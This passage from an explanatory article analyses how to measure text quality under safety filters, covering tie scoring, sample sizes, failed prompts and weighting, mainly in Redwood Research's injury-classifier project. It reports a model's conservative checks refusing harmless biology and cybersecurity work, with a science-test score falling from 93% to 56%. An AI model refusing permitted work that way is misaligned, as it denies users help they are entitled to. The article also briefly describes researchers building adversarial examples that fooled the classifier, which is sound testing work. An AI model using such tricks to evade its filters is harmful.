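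Both models can exactly reproduce the example of 20 wins, 25 losses and 55 ties, Davidson's with a strength ratio of 0.8 and *ν* = 2.46, and Rao and Kupper's with a strength ratio of 0.866 and *κ* = 3.46. The ratios differ because Rao and Kupper's threshold affects wins and losses as well as ties. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes more generally that the split between wins and losses in Rao and Kupper's model does not follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

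The two fits imply different results if raters had no tie option. Removing the tie parameter from Davidson's model gives the filtered generator 44.4%, the same as dropping ties. Removing it from Rao and Kupper's gives 46.4%. Half credit gives 47.5%, which is right if raters would choose at random whenever they now declare a tie. All three results are consistent with these counts, so the counts can't be used alone to determine which is best. A team that needs to know could ask some of the raters who declared a tie which completion they would pick if they had to.

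Some researchers who rank chatbots prefer models with explicit ties to half credit. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) discusses two such models as alternatives to counting a tie as half a win, and *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls half credit a heuristic and says that a model with explicit ties is more natural. This is a reasonable objection to putting half-wins into the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns ties zero probability. The objection is much weaker against the preference rate, which is just an average of scores and not a prediction of ties. Like Bradley–Terry, the tie models can't represent circular preferences, and *Prompt Perturbation* warns that forcing such preferences into them can distort the rankings.

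Davidson's model also supports counting a tie as half a win. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, explain that fitting it requires only each competitor's wins plus half its ties, along with the total number of ties. If every competitor meets every other equally often, the model ranks them in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. The model's ranking also matches the half-credit ranking when several filters each face the unfiltered generator equally often and share one tie parameter, because a filter's expected half-credit score in the model always rises with its strength. So a team that only wants to rank filters gains nothing by fitting Davidson's model.

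### What a tie can mean

Raters may declare a tie because the completions are almost identical, different but equally good, or both nonsense. They may also declare one because they can't decide between completions with different strengths, such as one that is funnier and one that fits the plot better. Researchers can also assign ties by rule without asking anyone, as Ziegler and colleagues did for some pairs in their direct evaluation.

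Counting a tie as half a win gives different kinds of evidence the same score. If ten raters all say two completions are equally good, the pair averages 0.5, and readers probably wouldn't notice if one completion replaced the other. If five raters prefer each completion, the pair also averages 0.5, but readers care about the difference and disagree about which is better. With one rater per pair, a tie from an undecided rater looks the same as a tie between identical texts.

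The instructions given to raters also affect the tie rate. In the Redwood direct evaluation, raters could choose "Equally Good" or "Equally Bad", but the team told them to use these options only if they truly couldn't decide. This should produce fewer ties than offering a tie as an ordinary third option. In Rao and Kupper's terms, stricter instructions lower the threshold *κ*, so tie rates from studies with different instructions aren't comparable.

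Merging "Equally Good" with "Equally Bad" discards a surprising amount of information. Suppose that every completion is either good or bad, and that raters declare a tie whenever both are of the same kind. For generator A, which is strong, 95% of completions are good before filtering and 90% after. For generator B, which is weak, the figures are 10% and 5%. In 1,000 comparisons for each generator, the expected results are as follows.

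| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered completion wins | 45 | 45 |
| Filtered completion loses | 95 | 95 |
| Equally good | 855 | 5 |
| Equally bad | 5 | 855 |
| Preference rate | 47.5% | 47.5% |

With the ties merged, the two sets of results are identical, as is any figure calculated from them, even though system A nearly always writes well and system B nearly always writes badly. The filter has doubled A's share of bad completions and halved B's share of good ones. Recording the two kinds of tie separately is enough to distinguish these cases, and it doesn't change the preference rate if both earn half credit. Redwood's stored comparisons had only one option for equal quality, so they don't show which kind of tie occurred.

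The largest study of what ties mean in comparisons of language models, *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses data from public "arena" websites. It examines whether a draw means that the models are equally good. On these sites, a visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks a winner or declares a draw. The site then updates the models' ratings, usually with a system borrowed from chess, and a draw moves the two ratings closer together.

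The team used three datasets: about 106,000 comparisons of text models, 24,000 of models that search for information, and 30,000 of models that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the comparisons were draws. The team went through each dataset in order and predicted every result from the current ratings before updating them. It tested four rating systems, each in two versions: one updated the ratings after every comparison, and the other skipped the update after a draw. Skipping these updates made the predictions more accurate in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, even though the team still had to predict draws. The average relative gain ranged from 0.5% to 3%, depending on the system. With Elo, the chess rating system, accuracy on the search data rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of comparisons at random made almost no difference, so the gain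 didn't come from using less data.

The team also had GPT-4.1 score the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 requests from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on requests that scored 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those that scored 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the models' ratings made almost no difference until it was in the top tenth, and even there draws were only 4% to 11% less likely. Tang and colleagues conclude that draws depend more on the request than on the models. They reason that any model can answer a very easy request and that a factual question leads both models to the same answer. Labeling good and bad ties separately would test this directly, but their analysis puts all draws in one category.

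These results are a reason to be careful about updating ratings after a draw, but they don't undermine counting a tie as half a win in a preference rate. If a filter makes no difference on easy prompts, readers lose nothing on those prompts, and the average should include them. The results do suggest that a preference rate depends on the mix of prompts. If half the prompts are so easy that everything ties, the rate is half as far from 50% as it would be on the other prompts alone.

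### How many comparisons are enough?

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, takes the opposite approach and discards all ties. Lee wanted to know how many judgments it takes to detect a small difference between two models. If one model wins a fraction 1/2 + *δ* of the decisive comparisons, the number needed for a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level is about

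*n* ≈ 2.63/*δ*².

A 10-point margin takes about 260 decisive comparisons, a 5-point margin about 1,050, and a 1-point margin about 26,000. The number of comparisons is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number needed.

Small margins are common in real data. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, six had margins of 10 points or less. The median margin among those six was 7.2 points, which takes about 506 decisive votes to detect. Six pairs are too few for a reliable percentage, but larger datasets show a similar pattern. Margins were this small in 710 of 5,016 comparisons in a collection of human preferences between generated images, and for 27 of 66 pairs of models on a site for comparing code. Lee concludes that when a study finds no difference, it is often because the study was too small.

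Lee calls discarding ties a best case, because a tie doesn't indicate which model is better and every remaining judgment does. This is right if only the number of decisive judgments matters. But raters also spend time on comparisons that end in ties. In the running example, the margin with ties dropped is 5.6 points, which requires about 850 decisive comparisons. With 55% ties, that means about 1,890 comparisons in total.

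Half credit needs the same 1,890. Under either rule, the usual test of whether the filtered generator differs from the unfiltered one uses the statistic

(wins − losses)/√(wins + losses),

which is −0.75 for the 100 comparisons in the example, well short of the ±1.96 needed for significance. Half credit halves the margin or more when ties are common, but it also makes the scores vary less, and the two effects cancel.

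Lee's own test of other tie rules gives a different impression. The margin at the tenth percentile (smaller than 90% of the others) was 13.3 points with ties dropped, 10.5 with half credit and 9.3 with ties counted against one of the models. Lee reports that the number of judgments needed rose from 186 to 300 and 385. The formula above gives lower numbers for these margins (149, 239 and 304), but they rise by about the same proportion. More importantly, the formula assumes that every comparison ends in a win or a loss, so using it with a half-credit margin overstates how much the scores vary and therefore how many comparisons are needed. In the running example, it would give about 4,200 instead of 1,890.

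Lee also found that ties were more common between closely matched models. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for pairs with margins of 10 points or less, and the correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575. This conflicts with Tang and colleagues' finding that similar ratings barely affect the chance of a draw. Lee compared tie rates across well-sampled pairs of models, while Tang and colleagues looked at individual comparisons, which could explain part of the disagreement. The tie rates also differ so much (11% in Lee's analysis, 30–40% in Tang and colleagues') that the two analyses may not have counted the same votes as ties.

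The Redwood team wanted to show that quality had not fallen by more than a small amount. A tie is evidence for that, so discarding ties would have removed useful evidence. It would also have reduced the sample. Estimating a preference rate to within two points takes about 2,400 comparisons, and if 55% of those are ties, only about 1,080 remain after the ties are discarded.

These numbers assume independent comparisons. That was approximately true of Lee's arena data, where almost every vote on a given pair of models involved a different prompt. Redwood's stored labels include at least four pairs per prompt, and judgments about the same prompt may be correlated. With *m* comparisons per prompt and a correlation of *r* between their scores, a study needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many comparisons. For example, with four comparisons per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, it would need 30% more.

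Choosing prompts carefully can sometimes reduce the number of judgments needed. Lee proves that when a difference is spread evenly over many kinds of prompt, no way of dividing the judgments among them does much better than following the prompts' natural frequencies. When a few kinds of prompt account for most of the difference, running a small study first to find them and then collecting more judgments on them helps. In a replay of stored judgments from MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, this raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%, but it didn't help on Chatbot Arena. Choosing prompts is more promising for filters, because the acceptance rates show in advance where a difference is possible. A team can send more of its comparisons to prompts where the filter rejects many outputs, as long as each prompt still has equal weight in the final average.

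## What happens when the filter accepts few completions or none?

When a filter rejects every stored completion for a prompt, there are no scores to average, so the analyst has to choose a score for that prompt. When it accepts only one or two, the average is unreliable. Both problems get worse as the filter gets stricter, so they matter most when a team is looking for the strictest filter it can use.

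### Scoring a failed prompt

Ziegler and colleagues give a failed prompt a score of 0, which counts it as a loss in every comparison. This makes sense for a system that outputs nothing, since most readers would prefer almost any sentence to a blank. It is also the most cautious rule, because no comparison score can be lower than 0.

The team also considered a fallback text. Under this rule, the system outputs "....." whenever it fails, and the failed prompt scores whatever that string would earn against an unfiltered completion. If a fraction *F* of prompts fail, the fallback scores *b* on average, and the filtered generator scores *Q*<sub>s</sub> on the prompts where it succeeds, then

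*Q* = (1 − *F*)*Q*<sub>s</sub> + *Fb*.

Scoring failures as 0 is the case *b* = 0, so the two rules differ by *Fb*. The team reports that the rules gave broadly similar results. This isn't surprising, because raters would prefer a row of dots only to a very bad sentence, and few prompts failed. In the team's direct evaluation, no classifier failed on more than 13 of 5,000 prompts, so even a fallback that tied every time would have added only 0.13 percentage points.

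A third option is to exclude failed prompts from the average, but this can make a filter look better just because it is stricter. Suppose that 80 of 100 prompts are ordinary scenes and 20 are fights. Two filters score 49% on the ordinary scenes. The lenient one scores 40% on the fights, while the strict one rejects every completion for them. With failed prompts excluded, the strict filter averages 49% and the lenient one 47.2%.

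| Rule for failed prompts | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | 47.2% | 39.2% |
| Fallback text that scores 10% | 47.2% | 41.2% |
| Exclude | 47.2% | 49.0% |

When failures are excluded, the strict filter wins because it is no longer scored on fight scenes. In the podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that the team needed some measure of quality because otherwise a classifier could just call everything unsafe. Excluding failures brings back most of that loophole, since a filter that accepts everything for one prompt and nothing for the rest would score 50%.

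The excluded prompts would also be unusual. Ziegler and colleagues list the prompts that failed in their direct evaluation, and many describe an injury or lead up to one. In one, the narrator has just felt a searing pain, and in another a character has just been stabbed. Others are harmless, such as a recipe for a magic potion and a scene where a character feels a tug on his fishing line. An average without these prompts leaves out the scenes that are hardest to continue safely and some of the filter's clearest mistakes.

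Scoring failures as 0 also gives a blank the same score as a slightly duller sentence that every reader would reject in favor of the original, even though some users would mind the blank much more. Publishing *F* and *Q*<sub>s</sub> separately lets readers apply whatever value of *b* they think is right.

### How many pairs does a prompt need?

A prompt can fail offline just because the team stored too few completions for it. To make this less likely, Ziegler and colleagues set the number of pairs for each prompt by the rule

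*M* = median(4, log(1 − *d*)/log(1 − *r*), 100),

where *r* is the prompt's acceptance rate at a threshold of 0.0007 and *d* is 0.9.

The chance that *n* random completions are all rejected is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 1 − *d* and solving for *n* gives the middle term, which is the number of completions needed for a 90% chance that at least one passes. Taking the median keeps the number of pairs between 4 and 100. Prompts with acceptance rates above about 44% get 4 pairs, and those below about 2.3% get 100.

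The team collected twice as many completions as the rule's stated aim requires, because the rule calculates a number of completions and the team collected that many pairs. When the number of pairs is between the minimum and the maximum, the chance of having at least one accepted completion is therefore 99% rather than the intended 90%. The expected number of accepted completions is about four and a half per prompt, whether the acceptance rate is 5% or 20%. It falls once the acceptance rate is below 2.3%, and is two at a rate of 1%.

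To estimate *r*, the team drew completions for each prompt until ten had scored below 0.0007. This takes about 500 draws at an acceptance rate of 2%, but nobody has to read the completions. An estimate based on ten acceptances has a standard error of about 30%. If the estimate is 30% too high for a hard prompt, the team collects too few pairs, and the chance that none of the stored completions passes the filter rises from 1% to about 3%.

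The threshold of 0.0007 was deliberately strict. The team's final thresholds were more than twice as high, so more completions passed and fewer prompts were left with none than the calculations for 0.0007 suggest. With a threshold below 0.0007, fewer completions would pass and more prompts would be left with none.

### Failing offline and failing live

For each prompt, the live system gets 100 draws, while the stored collection has 8 to 200 completions. A prompt can therefore fail offline when it would almost certainly succeed live, or succeed offline when it would often fail live. The table shows both chances for a filter with a threshold of 0.0007.

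| Acceptance rate | Stored pairs | Chance that no stored completion passes | Chance that 100 live draws all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.4% | practically zero |
| 10% | 22 | 1% | 0.003% |
| 4.5% | 50 | 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 100 | 1.8% | 13% |
| 1% | 100 | 13% | 37% |

The two chances are equal at an acceptance rate of about 4.5%, where the rule requires 50 pairs, or 100 completions. The offline estimate counts too many failures on easier prompts and too few on harder ones.

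The excess failures can matter because the differences between filters are small. If every prompt had a 1% chance of failing only because too few completions were stored, the estimate would drop by about half a percentage point, a quarter of the two-point loss the Redwood team was willing to accept.

The offline estimate misses some of the live system's failures, which distorts the score more for each hard prompt, though there are usually fewer such prompts. Suppose the filter accepts 2% of the completions for a prompt, and the accepted ones score 45%. If failures count as 0, the offline score averages about 44%, while the live system would average 39%. A filter that leaves many prompts in this range could look acceptable offline and still return nothing to many readers.

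Most of this error is easy to correct. The live system's chance of failing on a prompt is (1 − *a*)<sup>100</sup>, where *a* is the acceptance rate at the threshold under test, and a team can measure *a* by generating and classifying more completions. It can then multiply the average score of the stored accepted completions by the chance that the live system succeeds. This needs no new ratings if at least one of the prompt's stored completions passed. If none passed, the stored labels provide almost no information about how accepted text for that prompt would score. At an acceptance rate of 5%, for example, that text could score anywhere from 2.5% to 97.5%. The team would have to collect more comparisons for those prompts or report a range.

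### Bias when only a few completions pass

When some completions do pass, dividing by the actual number accepted still causes the small bias, which is easiest to see with one stored pair per prompt. Suppose the acceptance rate is 50% and the accepted-versus-rejected score *w* is 0.4, so the true preference rate is 0.5/2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45. The expected results for 100 such prompts are as follows.

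| What the filter accepts | Prompts | Accepted completions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both completions | 25 | 50 | 0.5 |
| One completion | 50 | 50 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 25 | 0 | none |

The 100 accepted completions average 0.45, which is correct. But the estimator first averages within each prompt, so a pair with two accepted completions produces only one prompt score. Of the 75 prompts with a score, 25 average 0.5 and 50 average 0.4, so the estimate is 0.433.

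With one pair per prompt, the bias makes the filter look 1.7 points worse than it is. Counting the 25 failed prompts as 0 lowers the average much more, to 32.5%. Both errors shrink quickly as pairs are added. With four pairs per prompt, the average is 44.3% when failed prompts are excluded and 44.1% when they are counted as 0.

For a filter that improves the writing, the bias raises the estimate instead. With *w* at 0.6, the true rate would be 55% and the one-pair estimate would average 56.7% before accounting for failures. Failures always lower the estimate, so the two errors partly cancel.

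Pooling all the accepted completions would remove the bias in this example, but only because every prompt has the same acceptance rate. When the rates differ, pooling gives too much weight to prompts with higher acceptance rates, by an amount that depends on how many pairs each prompt has. For example, suppose one prompt has an acceptance rate of 90% and a preference rate of 50%, and another has an acceptance rate of 10% and a preference rate of 40%. The true average preference rate is 45%, but with equal numbers of stored completions per prompt, pooling gives 49%.

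Choosing the number of pairs by the Redwood rule would give another pooled score, 46.2%. The easy prompt would have 4 pairs and about 7.2 accepted completions, while the hard one would have 22 pairs and about 4.4 accepted completions. The pooled score changes with the number of comparisons collected, even though the filter and the readers' preferences stay the same. Averaging within each prompt first avoids this and lets a team collect extra labels for hard prompts without giving those prompts extra weight.

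### Injuries on prompts that need many draws

Weighting prompts equally also matters for the injury rate. Ziegler and colleagues had a test set of about 100,000 story excerpts, each with one unfiltered completion that people had checked for injuries. Taking the fraction of accepted completions that contain an injury would give hard prompts too little weight, just as pooling does for quality.

In the interview with Filan, Ziegler explained that when most completions for a prompt involve injuries, the system fails more often than you would expect from the classifier's error rate on random completions. The system might need 20 draws to find a completion that the classifier accepts, and each draw is another chance for the classifier to miss an injury.

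For a single prompt with acceptance rate *a*, let *e* be the chance that a random completion contains an injury and the classifier accepts it. If the system draws completions until the classifier accepts one, the chance that the accepted completion contains an injury is *e*/*a*. If *e* is 0.01%, that chance is 0.011% when the acceptance rate is 90% and 0.2% when it is 5%.

In an extreme case, every completion for a prompt is harmful, and the classifier misses 1% of them. A system that draws once releases harmful text 1% of the time, but the rate rises to 63% if it draws up to 100 times until a completion passes.

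With only one labeled completion per prompt, the team couldn't average within prompts as it did for quality, which is why it used weights of 1/*a*, estimated from 100 extra completions per prompt. The estimated injury rate is

(total weight of accepted completions with an injury) / (total weight of all accepted completions).

The printed formula sums over the whole test set and omits the restriction to accepted completions. Taken literally, it would also count the injuries that the classifier caught, making the result at least hundreds of times too high.

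Both estimates give an accepted completion less weight when more of the prompt's other completions also pass the filter. The quality estimator does this by averaging the prompt's accepted completions, dividing by how many there are. When only one completion is labeled, multiplying by 1/*a* has the same effect.

The baseline classifier accepted about 73,000 completions, two of which contained injuries, for an unweighted rate of 0.0027%. The correction raised this only slightly, to 0.0030%, which means that the two missed injuries had a combined weight of about 3. If one of them had come from a prompt with a weight of 100, the estimate would have been about 0.1%, more than thirty times higher.

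The team's 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.007%, but the team warns that the true uncertainty is probably larger. It computed the interval by repeatedly resampling the test prompts, which can't reveal a rare, heavily weighted miss that isn't in the data.

The paper calls this estimator unbiased in its introduction but slightly biased in an appendix footnote. The live system stops after 100 draws, so no prompt should have a weight above 100. When *a* is very small, 100 extra completions may not be enough to measure it. Dividing by a noisy estimate of *a* also makes the weights too high on average, by roughly a quarter at an acceptance rate of 5%. Some of this error cancels because the weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator.

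Ziegler told Filan that the team realized the simple fraction measured the wrong thing only after collecting the labels. The weights let the team keep those labels, about two for each of 100,000 completions, instead of paying for new ones.

### Systems that refuse

Many deployed systems don't redraw when a classifier rejects an answer. They refuse the request or pass it to another model. Refusing after one draw gives the classifier only one chance to miss something harmful, but with a strict filter like Redwood's it would greatly lower the preference rate. The filter rejects about 27% of random completions, so about 27% of prompts would get no completion. Even if accepted completions were preferred 49% of the time on every prompt, the overall preference rate would be around 36%, counting each missing completion as a loss.

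A filter that refuses therefore has to reject very little. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with dangerous requests, such as those about chemical or biological weapons. Its paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version, which checked inputs and outputs separately, increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. The newer version checks each answer together with the request that led to it, and refused 0.05% of harmless queries in one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

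The earlier figure is uncertain, since Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the rise in refusals on ordinary traffic wasn't statistically significant. Still, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the newer system, says the 0.38% refusal rate and the extra computation made the first version less practical to deploy.

A preference rate would be almost useless for comparing the two versions. Refusing 0.05% of queries could lower it by at most 0.05 percentage points, even if every refusal counted as a loss, and measuring it that precisely would take about 3.8 million independent comparisons. When a filter rarely intervenes and doesn't change the answers it allows, the refusal rate is a much better measure because refusals are easy to count.

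But an average refusal rate doesn't show who gets refused. If one request in 200 were about laboratory biology and all of the refusals fell on those requests, a rate of 0.05% would mean refusing one in ten of them. For example, Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says that the safety checks on Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, are deliberately conservative and sometimes block harmless technical work in biology and cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5*, a report by the independent model tester Vals AI, describes so many refusals in these areas that Vals AI had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer whatever Fable 5 refused.

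According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, counting the refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score on Vals AI's index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The fallback model must have answered at least 37% of the science questions. Someone who saw only the overall score would conclude that the filter barely affected performance.

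The refusal rate also leaves out what the user gets instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a classifier can stop a request before the model starts to answer or partway through its answer. The user can then edit the message and try again, or send it to a less capable model. A blank reply, half an answer and a good answer from another model all count as one intervention, but some are worse for the user than others.

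Like the Redwood team, benchmark testers have to choose how to score these cases. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has enough detail to compare all three rules on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test. Fallback models helped with 23 of the 267 tasks. Vals AI reports the first two scores below, and the third can be calculated from its figures.

| Rule | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count fallback-assisted answers | 227 of 267 | 85.0% |
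| Count fallback-assisted tasks as failures | 211 of 267 | 79.0% |
| Exclude fallback-assisted tasks | 211 of 244 | 86.5% |

Excluding the tasks gives the highest score, as it did for the strict story filter. The fallback matters much more here than it did for Redwood because it is another capable model, which can often complete the task, rather than a row of dots. 16 of the 23 fallback-assisted tasks passed.

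Rates for the same system can also differ because they count different things. Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, notes that Anthropic expected Fable 5 to use its fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. In its own tests, Artificial Analysis saw the fallback in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens, the small pieces of text that models generate. This doesn't show whether the newer model's filter intervened less often, because a few long fallback answers can contain as many tokens as a lot of short ones.

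## How closely does the offline estimate match direct human comparison?

Ziegler and colleagues tested their offline estimate by using it to set the thresholds for four filters and then evaluating each one directly. The offline target was a preference rate near 49%, and the direct results were between 49.2% and 49.6%. These figures agree closely, but the four filters were so similar that this was almost the same test four times. Both measures also relied on people reading single sentences, so both could leave the same problems undetected.

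### The thresholds and the direct results

During development, the team had set each threshold to give a KL divergence of 0.5, because an early evaluation had found no significant loss of quality at that level. For the final experiment, it used the offline estimate instead. The requirement that the lower 95% confidence bound stay above 48% put the estimates near 49%. (One appendix still attributes the published thresholds, 0.0017 to 0.0021, to the KL rule, so it's unclear how much the change of rule altered them.)

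The four classifiers differed in their training data. The team trained the baseline on labeled story excerpts, then added one more kind of adversarial example, which is text designed to fool the classifier, at each later step. Contractors wrote some examples by hand, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those to make more, and contractors wrote others with software that suggested word substitutions. The team then compared each filter's output with unfiltered output on 5,000 prompts.

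| Training data | Preference rate | Failed prompts | Completions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49.3% | 4 | 27% |
| Plus handwritten examples | 49.6% | 3 | 29% |
| Plus paraphrases | 49.2% | 9 | 30% |
| Plus tool-assisted rewrites | 49.4% | 13 | 26% |

Each preference rate has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. The last column is calculated from the published error rates and includes both safe and injurious completions.

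Individually, these results barely show any loss of quality, since most of the intervals reach 50%, but the evidence is stronger when they are combined. The paper lists all 29 failed prompts, and none of them appears under two classifiers. If every filter had been tested on the same 5,000 prompts, some overlap would be likely, because a prompt that is hard to continue safely under one classifier is often hard under the others too. The team therefore probably used different prompts for each filter, which makes the four results roughly independent. Their average is 49.4% with a margin of about 0.35 points, so the filters did make the output slightly worse. Redwood Research's May 2022 blog post about the project gave a similar rounded figure, saying that raters thought the unfiltered completion was better about 51% of the time.

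The direct results also suggest that the team's code didn't reverse the labels, although one reading of the appendix's formula would reverse them. If the code had reversed them, filters chosen at an estimated 49% would have scored about 51% in direct comparison, more than a percentage point above all four results.

### Ties without raters

A margin of 0.7 points is surprisingly narrow for 5,000 comparisons. It would have been 1.39 points if raters had picked a winner every time, but Ziegler and colleagues recorded a tie without asking a rater when both completions in a pair passed the filter. This detail appears in the third version of the paper but not in the final text.

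This rule doesn't bias the score, toward 50% or otherwise. The filtered completion always passes, so the rule applies whenever the unfiltered one would have passed too. In such pairs, the filtered completion would earn half a point on average from human judgments, so the rule only replaces a noisy judgment with its known average.

For the baseline filter, about 27% of pairs needed a rater. If raters pick a winner in all of these and split about evenly, the standard deviation of a single score is √(0.27 × 0.25) = 0.26, compared with 0.5 when raters judge every pair. Dividing 0.26 by √5,000 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.72 points, which matches the published margin.

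To reach a given margin of error, a study with this rule needs only (1 − *a*)² times as many ratings, where *a* is the mean acceptance rate. One factor of 1 − *a* comes from skipping pairs, and the other comes from the lower variance, which reduces the number of pairs the study needs. At a rejection rate of 27%, the study needs about a fourteenth as many ratings, so testing 100 filters to within two points would take about 18,000 ratings instead of 240,000. This weakens the argument that direct evaluation is too expensive, although the team would still have to wait for raters after every change. The reduction is smaller for stricter filters, and is only a factor of four at a rejection rate of 50%.

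The rule also leaves part of the system untested, because it assumes that the live system's accepted completions have the same distribution as accepted completions drawn directly from the unfiltered generator. The direct evaluation might otherwise have checked this assumption. Suppose a software bug damaged everything the filtered system released, so that raters preferred the unfiltered completion 60% of the time in every pair. The true preference rate for the filtered system would be 40%. Under the rule, 73% of pairs would still count as ties, so the study would report 47.3%. A team that wants to catch such bugs should send at least a small random sample of the automatic ties to raters.

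Anyone reusing the data should keep the automatic ties separate from the ties raters chose. Dropping all the ties would give something close to the accepted-versus-rejected score *w* instead of the preference rate.

### What readers thought of the rejected text

Because *Q* − 1/2 = (1 − *a*)(*w* − 1/2), the published figures are enough to work out *w* approximately. The last classifier failed on 13 of 5,000 prompts. If those counted as losses, as they did offline, its preference rate on the remaining prompts was about 49.5%. It rejected about 26.3% of completions, so the loss of roughly half a point implies

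*w* ≈ 50% − 0.47/0.263 ≈ 48%.

The margin is 0.7/0.263, or about 2.7 points. The same calculation gives 48%, 49% and 48% for the other three classifiers, in table order. Combining all four gives about 48%, with a margin of 1.2 points. These figures are calculated from rounded numbers, and the team did not publish them.

When readers compared a completion the filter accepted with one it rejected, they preferred the rejected one about 52% of the time. The filters were removing neither the best writing nor mostly bad writing, and about 91% of what the baseline filter rejected contained no injury.

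The fraction in this calculation has to be the share of random completions that the filter rejects. Redwood Research's blog post says that the classifier rejected over half of proposed completions, but that is the rate during resampling. Using 55% for the last classifier would put *w* at about 49% and make the rejected text look less appealing than it was.

The 48% minimum for *Q* allowed a much larger drop in *w*. At a rejection rate of 26.3%, and ignoring failures, a two-point drop in *Q* corresponds to a drop of 2/0.263, or about 7.6 points, in *w*. A filter could therefore have met the minimum even if readers preferred the rejected text 57.6% of the time. That may be acceptable when the aim is to limit the average effect on readers, but a two-point allowance is less strict than it sounds. For a filter that rejects 10% of completions, the same allowance would permit a 20-point drop in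 *w*.

### How demanding was the test?

The offline estimates had a margin of error of about one point, judging by an estimate near 49% with a lower bound of 48%. Combining this with the 0.7-point margin for a direct evaluation gives a margin of about 1.2 points for the difference between the two measures. The observed differences were 0.2 to 0.6 points, so they could easily be chance. The agreement therefore rules out a large error in the offline estimate, such as three points, but not an error of one point, which is half the loss the team was willing to accept.

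Averaging the four filters cuts the margin of error of the direct results to 0.35 points, but it helps the offline estimates less because they presumably used the same stored comparisons and so share much of their error. The offline estimates may also be slightly too favorable, since the team chose the thresholds using the same labels that produced the estimates. The direct results were above the target, so any such effect was too small to see here.

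A more serious limitation is that the team directly tested each classifier only once, at the threshold it had chosen. All four filters rejected between 26% and 30% of completions and scored about the same. Estimating 49.4% for every filter would have matched the direct results more closely than the offline estimates did. The tests show that the offline estimate was about right for filters of this kind, but not whether it can distinguish a harmless filter from a damaging one.

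Testing that would require filters with clearly different effects. A team could set one classifier's threshold to reject a quarter, a half and three quarters of completions, and compare the offline and direct results at each setting. It could also include a deliberately bad filter, such as one that rejects the most vivid sentences. If the offline estimate for that filter were 42% and direct comparison gave a similar figure, this would be much stronger evidence than another match near 49%.

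The most important gap in the direct evaluation is at stricter thresholds, which a team might well need. In September 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* described a completion in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, well below the thresholds in use, and one of the researchers found it in only about 40 minutes with the team's rewriting tools. Rejecting this example would have required a threshold of 0.0010 or lower. The team had collected enough stored comparisons to estimate quality down to about 0.0007, but its direct evaluation didn't go that low. A lower threshold wouldn't have solved the problem for long, since an attacker could look for an example with an even lower score.

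In the same article, Redwood Research wrote that its May post had been too positive and its results were weaker than it had hoped. This criticism concerned how easily people could still fool the classifier. It didn't revise the quality comparison, so it's no reason to doubt the 49% figure, but it makes the quality of stricter filters more important.

### Different instructions for ties

The two measures may also have treated ties differently, since the direct evaluation discouraged raters from declaring them. If the stored comparisons had more ties, the offline estimate would be closer to 50%.

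At these thresholds, the difference between the two measures would have been too small to detect. Suppose that raters who always pick a winner prefer the accepted completion 48% of the time. A second group that declares a tie in half of its comparisons but otherwise has the same preferences would give the accepted completions an average score of 49%. With 27% of completions rejected, the preference rates would be 49.5% and 49.7%, well short of the 1.2-point difference needed to tell the two measures apart.

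The instructions could matter a lot for a filter that does more damage. In the earlier example, a tie option raised the preference rate from 45% to 47.5%, so an offline estimate and a direct evaluation could disagree by 2.5 percentage points even if their raters had the same tastes. A team that plans to check its offline estimates should therefore use the same instructions and answer options in both studies.

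### What counts as quality?

Agreement between two measures is less reassuring if both use a poor definition of quality. The Redwood labelers had detailed instructions on what counts as an injury but much looser ones on quality. In his interview with Filan, Ziegler said the team gave raters a few bullet points and 30 examples, and told them that a good continuation should be reasonable, grammatical and coherent, and make sense as part of the story. He agreed with Filan that this was "quite subjective", but argued that the exact measure didn't matter much for this research as long as the team used it consistently.

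Consistency is enough for comparing two filters or checking an offline estimate against new ratings. It doesn't show that a filter preserves what a particular audience values, because both sets of ratings can leave out the same thing. For example, raters who are checking whether a sentence makes sense may rate two sensible sentences as tied even if one is much duller.

The choice of readers can matter as much as the instructions. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) tries to explain why studies comparing stories by people and language models have reached conflicting results. In one earlier study, average readers favored a model's writing over that of top writers, while in another, literary experts favored a professional writer. The paper identifies two main types of reader, one of which, made up largely of lay readers, gives most weight to features such as sentence complexity, readability and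 varied vocabulary. The paper also criticizes the assumption that averaging a group's ratings objectively measures literary quality.

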